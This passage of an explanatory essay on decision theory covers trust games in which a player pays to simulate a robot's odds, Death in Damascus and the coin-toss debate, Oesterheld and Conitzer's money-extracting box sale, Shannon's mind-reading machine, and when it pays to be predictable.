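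Bob therefore has a reason to lower any higher rate to 83.3 per cent. But a robot with those odds makes Alice nothing on average, so she loses $2,000 if she checks it. She won't check, so she faces the same choice as in the original game, between trusting blindly and walking out, and she walks out. Bob could have made $20,000 from a robot that always cooperated, but he can't convince her that he would send one.

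Bob's plan resembles that of the chooser with two coins, but that chooser's predictor followed a fixed rule. Alice loses money when a robot does this to her, and she can refuse to play.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same problem arises more widely. If the robot sees Alice's choice before it acts, a simulation that reveals the robot's odds never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium without simulation. The theorem assumes that the robot never chooses a response when another would be better for both players. Such a robot can treat Alice badly unless she makes the choice Bob wants, and it can make even that choice worth no more to her than the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the robot does (in the trust game, the $0 from walking out). She then has no reason to pay for a simulation.

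### How partial trust can restore cooperation

Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice has a safer way to invest and the robot can't tell whether she has used it. For example, she could secretly register the business in a country with higher taxes and more secure banks. With this *partial trust*, each of them makes $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and the robot can steal only $25,000 if it defects.

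If *c* is the robot's chance of cooperating, full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust when

20*c* − 100(1 − *c*) ≥ 10*c* − 25(1 − *c*),

with the sums in thousands of dollars. This gives *c* ≥ 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. Bob can still lower the odds from 100 per cent, but he now has a reason to stop there. At 88.2 per cent he averages $29,400 if Alice trusts the robot fully. Just below that, she switches to partial trust and he averages about $11,800. If he lowers the odds further, the most he can make from partial trust is about $14,300.

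Alice expects nearly $5,900 from a robot that cooperates 88.2 per cent of the time, which is more than the simulation costs. But the simulation is worthwhile only if Bob might have sent a worse robot. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob usually sends the 88.2 per cent robot and sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes pays for the simulation, then gives full trust if she finds the first robot and walks out if she finds the second. Otherwise she gives partial trust without running the simulation.

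If Alice partly trusts a robot without simulating it, she loses $25,000 when the robot always defects. A $2,000 simulation is therefore worth buying only if there is at least an 8 per cent chance of meeting such a robot, so Bob sends the defecting robot 8 per cent of the time. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time, which makes Bob's two robots equally profitable. She averages about $3,400 and he about $17,200.

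| Alice's information and options | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | $0 | $0 |
| Exact action; full trust or none | $17,600 | $20,000 |
| Odds only; full trust or none | $0 | $0 |
| Odds only; full, partial or no trust | $3,400 | $17,200 |

If Alice can learn the exact action, adding partial trust changes neither player's average. Both players do better then than when she can learn only the odds, so Bob gains from being easier to predict. Simulation makes a better outcome possible but doesn't ensure it, because walking out remains an equilibrium in all these games. If Alice expects a robot that always defects, she has no reason to pay to confirm it.

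The safer option must also offer a better ratio of gain to loss. With full trust, Alice could gain $20,000 or lose $100,000, a ratio of 1 to 5. With partial trust, she could gain $10,000 or lose $25,000, a ratio of 1 to 2.5. If the safer option were simply to invest half, she could gain $10,000 or lose $50,000, which is still 1 to 5. She would then be equally willing to invest all, half or nothing when her chance of gaining was 83.3 per cent, and Bob could again lower that chance until her expected profit disappeared. The theorem also requires Bob's return from full trust to be high enough that he doesn't want to settle for less than full trust.

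### When Bob should want to keep something hidden

If Bob wants Alice's trust, he may be able to lower her cost of inspection by making the robot easier to understand or paying part of the bill. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that he could make a thorough check free, since Alice would always be tempted to do less work or keep some of the subsidy. If Alice can trust partially and the simulation reveals only the odds, she profits in the equilibrium above as long as the simulation costs less than about $4,760. With exact simulation, the limit is about $16,700.

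They relate their work to research by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass on *translucent players*, who choose a plan and may reveal any later change of mind. In effect, each player gets a free but unreliable check on the other. With Gauthier's payoffs, suppose that two people intend to cooperate and one considers defecting. If the other notices with probability *t* and then defects too, switching is worth *t*/3 + (1 − *t*) on average. Cooperating is worth 2/3, so switching is worse if *t* is above 1/2. The check is useful even though it is often wrong, because it can catch a last-minute change of mind that an earlier inspection would miss.

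More accurate simulation can leave both Alice and Bob worse off. Suppose Bob has to keep his profits from the deal in a password-protected account. If Alice can simulate his exact choices, she can learn the password and steal the money. Bob foresees this and refuses to deal with her, so neither of them profits. If she can learn only the probability of each choice, a randomly generated password keeps the money safe, and the deal can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct games in which revealing these probabilities helps both players but revealing the exact action does not. Bob then needs Alice to be able to predict whether he will steal from her, but not which password he will use.

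## Games in which the chooser gains by being mispredicted whatever it does

In some decision problems, a wrong prediction leaves the chooser better off than a right one, whatever the chooser does. Choosing a password is like this, because Bob's password protects his money only as long as Alice can't guess it.

### An appointment with Death

The best-known example is Death in Damascus, a case in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) that is based on an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham used a version of the story in his play *Sheppey*, according to *Death in Damascus*, a web page that reproduces the passage.

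To turn this into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper suppose that Death works from an appointment book based on very accurate predictions made weeks in advance. A person dies if and only if the book correctly lists the city they will be in. The man knows all this, so he takes being in either city as strong evidence that his appointment is there.

If Death's predictions are right with probability R, the man survives with probability 1 − R whichever city he chooses. If Death is 99 per cent accurate, for example, he has a 1 per cent chance of surviving. He survives only if Death predicts wrongly, whereas a one-boxer in Newcomb's problem can do well even when the predictor is right.

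A fair coin that Death can't foresee raises the man's chance of survival to one half. Suppose he stays in Damascus with probability *p*. If Death goes to the city the man is more likely to choose, the man survives with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. If Death goes to Damascus with probability *p*, the man survives with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Both probabilities reach their maximum of one half when *p* is one half. In Newcomb's problem, a coin gains at most $500, and only against the right kind of predictor. The man needn't know what kind of predictor Death is, because anyone who must pick one city without foreseeing the toss will miss him half the time.

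A program that did the opposite of Death's forecast would do even better, provided it had time to compute the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor can leave such a program with nothing by always predicting that it will two-box. Death has no such safe default, because whichever city he writes down, the program goes to the other one and survives.

### Paying for the coin

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who sells the man a fair coin for a small fee. Death can foresee whether the man will buy the coin, but not how it will land. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's argument that causal decision theory never recommends buying it. Let survival be worth 10 units and death 0, and let *d* be the fee. If the man thinks there is a probability *x* that Death is in Damascus, causal decision theory gives his options these values:

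- Going to Aleppo is worth 10*x*.
- Staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − *x*).
- Letting the coin decide is worth 5 − *d*.

The values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, and the coin is never the best option. But people who choose a city without the coin average only 10(1 − R), while people who buy it average 5 − *d*. Judged by these averages, the coin is worth buying at any fee below 10(R − 1/2), which is half the value of the man's life if Death is a perfect predictor.

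Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a version in which the man values his life at $1,000 and the coin costs $1. Under causal decision theory, the coin is worth $499 and at least one of the cities is worth $500 or more. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse to buy the coin. Under functional decision theory, which they defend, Death's location depends on the output of the man's decision procedure. If that output were "Aleppo", Death would be in Aleppo, and likewise for Damascus, so choosing either city is worth nothing, while buying the coin is worth $499.

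Evidential decision theory also recommends the coin, because buying it is good news about the man's chances. Levinstein and Soares think this is the right answer for the wrong reason. In another of their cases, an evidential decision theorist pays a blackmailer $1,000 because paying is evidence that her house has no termites, although paying has no effect on whether it does.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* also considers a man who has no coin to buy and must pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If he is 90 per cent sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899 under causal decision theory. As he becomes more inclined to flee, he becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive. Both options are worth $499.50 when he is 50.05 per cent sure that he will stay, and James Joyce's version of causal decision theory then permits either. The man may therefore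 pay $1 and die in Aleppo, whereas a functional decision theorist stays in Damascus and dies without paying.

In Levinstein and Soares's Death on Olympus, the man can do well by being predictable. He can go to either of two cities for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies on the mountain, he gets to talk to the gods, which he values at $1,501. The climb is therefore worth $500 if Death is waiting for him there and −$1 if Death is elsewhere. Causal decision theory rules out the climb, because either city would be better wherever Death is. But a Death who predicts perfectly would meet him in whichever city he chose, leaving him with nothing, so a functional decision theorist climbs the mountain and gets $500. Choosing between the cities with a free, unforeseeable coin would bring $500 on average if Death waits in one of them, the same amount a perfectly predictable climber gets.

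### Can causal decision theorists value the coin?

In his blog post *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies that Ahmed's argument leaves out how deliberation changes the man's beliefs. A causal decision theorist who leans towards either city becomes more confident that Death is there, and so starts to prefer the other. He seems to settle only when exactly undecided, and something other than deliberation must then break the tie. William Harper said that such a person has reasoned themselves "into becoming a chance device". If Death can't foresee how the tie will break, the man gets the benefit of a coin toss without paying for it.

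Schwarz therefore compares four cases, which differ in what Death can foresee.

| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theorist's average | Evidential decision theorist's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument needs the third row. Schwarz argues that even there, causal decision theory doesn't recommend staying undecided. An undecided man can be certain that Death will find him, so any definite choice looks better. But once he is sure he will make a particular choice, it looks worse than some alternative, so the theory recommends nothing. Schwarz admits that this is awkward, but adds that deciding to toss the coin is at least the best of these unstable states.

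He also questions whether tossing the coin is obviously right, using a case in which the man loses his arms if he tosses it. A man who is sure he will toss it thinks Death has had to guess, so walking straight to Aleppo would give him the same even chance of survival and let him keep his arms. This reasoning has the same weakness as Pruss's argument about the firm one-boxer, because Death probably expected a man who would change his mind like this to walk to Aleppo.

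Lu doubts that Death could foresee the tie-break, because a Death who relied on statistics would have no relevant past cases, and one who simulated the man's deliberation would only reach the same indecision. The second argument seems incomplete, because whatever breaks the tie happens in the man's brain, and a simulation of the whole brain would reproduce it unless the tie-break depended on something random.

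Lu would refuse to pay for the coin even if Death can foresee the tie-break. Lu compares two penalty kicks against goalkeepers who save 99 per cent of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. One goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face, so the gadget deprives him of information and is worth using. The other chooses a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks using the gadget against him would leave a scar and bring no benefit.

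But if the second goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of ordinary shots, kickers who don't use the gadget score once in a hundred attempts and kickers who do score half the time. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists would do badly in Ahmed's case and blames the situation, much as Lewis did in Newcomb's problem. Both sides agree that it helps to be unpredictable. A causal decision theorist who could bind himself, before Death made the prediction, to toss the coin would also pay for it.

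### An offer designed to make the buyer lose

Newcomb's predictor gives money away, so it has no obvious reason to set up the game. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game that a predictor could play for profit. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

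If the buyer buys a box, there is a 25 per cent chance that it contains $3. His average result is therefore

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Evidential and functional decision theorists buy nothing and lose nothing. A causal decision theorist instead asks how likely each box is to be full, regardless of what he now does. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first or the second box, and *p*₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two sums add up to 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of them must be one half or more. The buyer therefore values at least one of the boxes at

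0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more, and buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents.

With a $3 prize, the seller makes money only if she is right more than two thirds of the time, but she can offer a smaller prize if she is less accurate. If her accuracy is 1/2 + ε, any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) will lead a causal decision theorist to buy and still make her a profit. At 55 per cent accuracy, she could offer $2.10. The buyer would value one of the boxes at at least 5 cents above its price, but would lose 5.5 cents on average.

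The result changes if the buyer picks a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. If she expects him to buy one of the boxes, she fills the other, and he finds the $3 half the time. He gains 50 cents on average, which is the lowest value a causal decision theorist could put on the better box. If she expects him to buy nothing, she fills both boxes and he gains $2.

A causal decision theorist might not use a coin even if he has one. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he never strictly prefers tossing it to buying the box that looks better. When the boxes look equally good, he might toss it, but he might instead follow a rule the seller can predict, such as taking the first box in alphabetical order.

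The seller can also penalise randomising, as the predictor does in Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem. The table gives the buyer's average result if the seller can tell when he will use a coin.

| Seller's response to a coin | Buy a box without a coin | Let a coin pick the box | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills one box as usual | −$0.25 | +$0.50 | $0 |
| Leaves both boxes empty | −$0.25 | −$1.00 | $0 |

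If the seller leaves the boxes empty because she *predicts* a coin toss, a causal decision theorist may suspect that they are empty and buy nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that she could watch him choose and remove the money if he tosses a coin. Tossing it would then *cause* the boxes to be empty, so he wouldn't do it. This returns him to the original game, where he buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

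They also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A causal decision theorist foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the original offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory, but discuss ways to modify the theory. A buyer who on Tuesday followed the plan he would have committed to on Monday wouldn't pay to cancel, but he would still lose money in the original game, which involves only one decision. A buyer who considered several sets of probabilities, and judged each box by the worst of them, would buy neither box but could still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

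### How unpredictable people are

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, and people who try to be unpredictable are often predictable enough for that. In the 1950s, D. W. Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine to play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, Hagelbarger (1956) presented it as a step towards computers that could adjust to a changing environment.

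His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version and described it in a 1953 memo. According to Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), the machine secretly predicts whether a person will move a lever left or right. It scores a point if the prediction is right, and the person scores if it is wrong. It searches the person's earlier moves for patterns and predicts that they will continue. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* describes the method as a model with only eight states.

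Shannon wrote in the memo that his machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing the game than to John von Neumann's. In *The Purloined Letter*, Poe describes a boy who wins by working out how his opponents think. In von Neumann's game theory, the optimal strategy is to choose each side at random with equal odds. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent. Shannon's machine can do better only if its opponents fail to randomise. According to Duane Bailey, who wrote an online version of the machine, Shannon believed that people are bad at behaving randomly.

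Two measured rates support him. Aaronson's key-guessing program guessed correctly roughly 70 per cent of the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, which means it won about 62 per cent of the rounds that didn't end in a tie. A more recent program, described in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), plays Shannon's game by continually updating a model of how its human opponent makes decisions.

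If Death could predict people no better than these programs, people would survive 30 to 38 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they chose by tossing a coin. A seller offering a $3 prize would make 10 cents per sale if he predicted correctly 70 per cent of the time, but would lose 14 cents if he did so 62 per cent of the time. To make a profit at 62 per cent, he would have to cut the prize to less than about $2.63.

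These rates come from people who made many quick choices in a row. They may not apply to someone who makes a single, carefully considered choice, since the predictor then has no series of similar choices to learn from. But someone who thinks carefully may follow reasons that are easier to predict than a careless key press.

### When one person faces both kinds of game

People may meet some predictors who reward them for being readable and others who profit from it. Suppose that predictors read a certain person correctly with the same probability *s* in every game, perhaps because the person's face gives them away. A share *t* of the games are Newcomb problems, in which the person always one-boxes. The rest are guessing games, in which the person wins a stake S if the predictor is wrong and nothing otherwise. The average winnings per game are

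*ts*M + (1 − *t*)(1 − *s*)S.

Each percentage point of readability adds *t*M/100 from Newcomb problems and costs (1 − *t*)S/100 in guessing games. The person should therefore want to be as readable as possible if *t*M is greater than (1 − *t*)S, and as unreadable as possible if it is smaller. No intermediate level is better than both extremes. The condition for readability can also be written as

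*t* > S/(M + S).

If S is $1,000 and M is the usual $1,000,000, it pays to be readable when more than one game in 1,001 is a Newcomb problem. If S is also $1,000,000, more than half the games must be Newcomb problems. The table uses S = $500,000, for which the threshold is one third.

| Person | A quarter of games are Newcomb problems | Half of games are Newcomb problems |
|---|---|---|
| Always read correctly | $250,000 | $500,000 |
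| Read correctly half the time | $312,500 | $375,000 |
| Never read correctly | $375,000 | $250,000 |
| Always read correctly in Newcomb problems; tosses an unforeseeable coin in guessing games | $437,500 | $625,000 |

The formula assumes one-boxing, but someone whom predictors get right only half the time would make K more in each Newcomb problem by two-boxing. If the choice is between being perfectly predictable and being unpredictable, this replaces M with M − 2K in the condition and hardly changes the threshold. Someone whom predictors *always* get wrong would do best of all by two-boxing, getting M + K from every Newcomb problem and S from every guessing game, but only until the predictors noticed their mistakes.

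The person in the last row of the table avoids the trade-off. They average *t*M + (1 − *t*)S/2, which is more than they would get by being perfectly readable in every game or unpredictable in every game. Predictors can know that this person always one-boxes in Newcomb problems and always tosses a coin in guessing games, as long as they can't foresee how the coin will land. The person must be able to tell which kind of game they are in, and the coin helps only if the predictor doesn't penalise its use.

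The timing of the toss also matters. Death writes down a city before the man tosses his coin, so it doesn't matter if the man's face later reveals the result. But a goalkeeper who watches the kicker's muscles is still learning during the run-up, so a kicker who tossed a coin in the changing room would give the result away as he would any other decision. Lu's kicker should therefore use the gadget at the moment of the kick.
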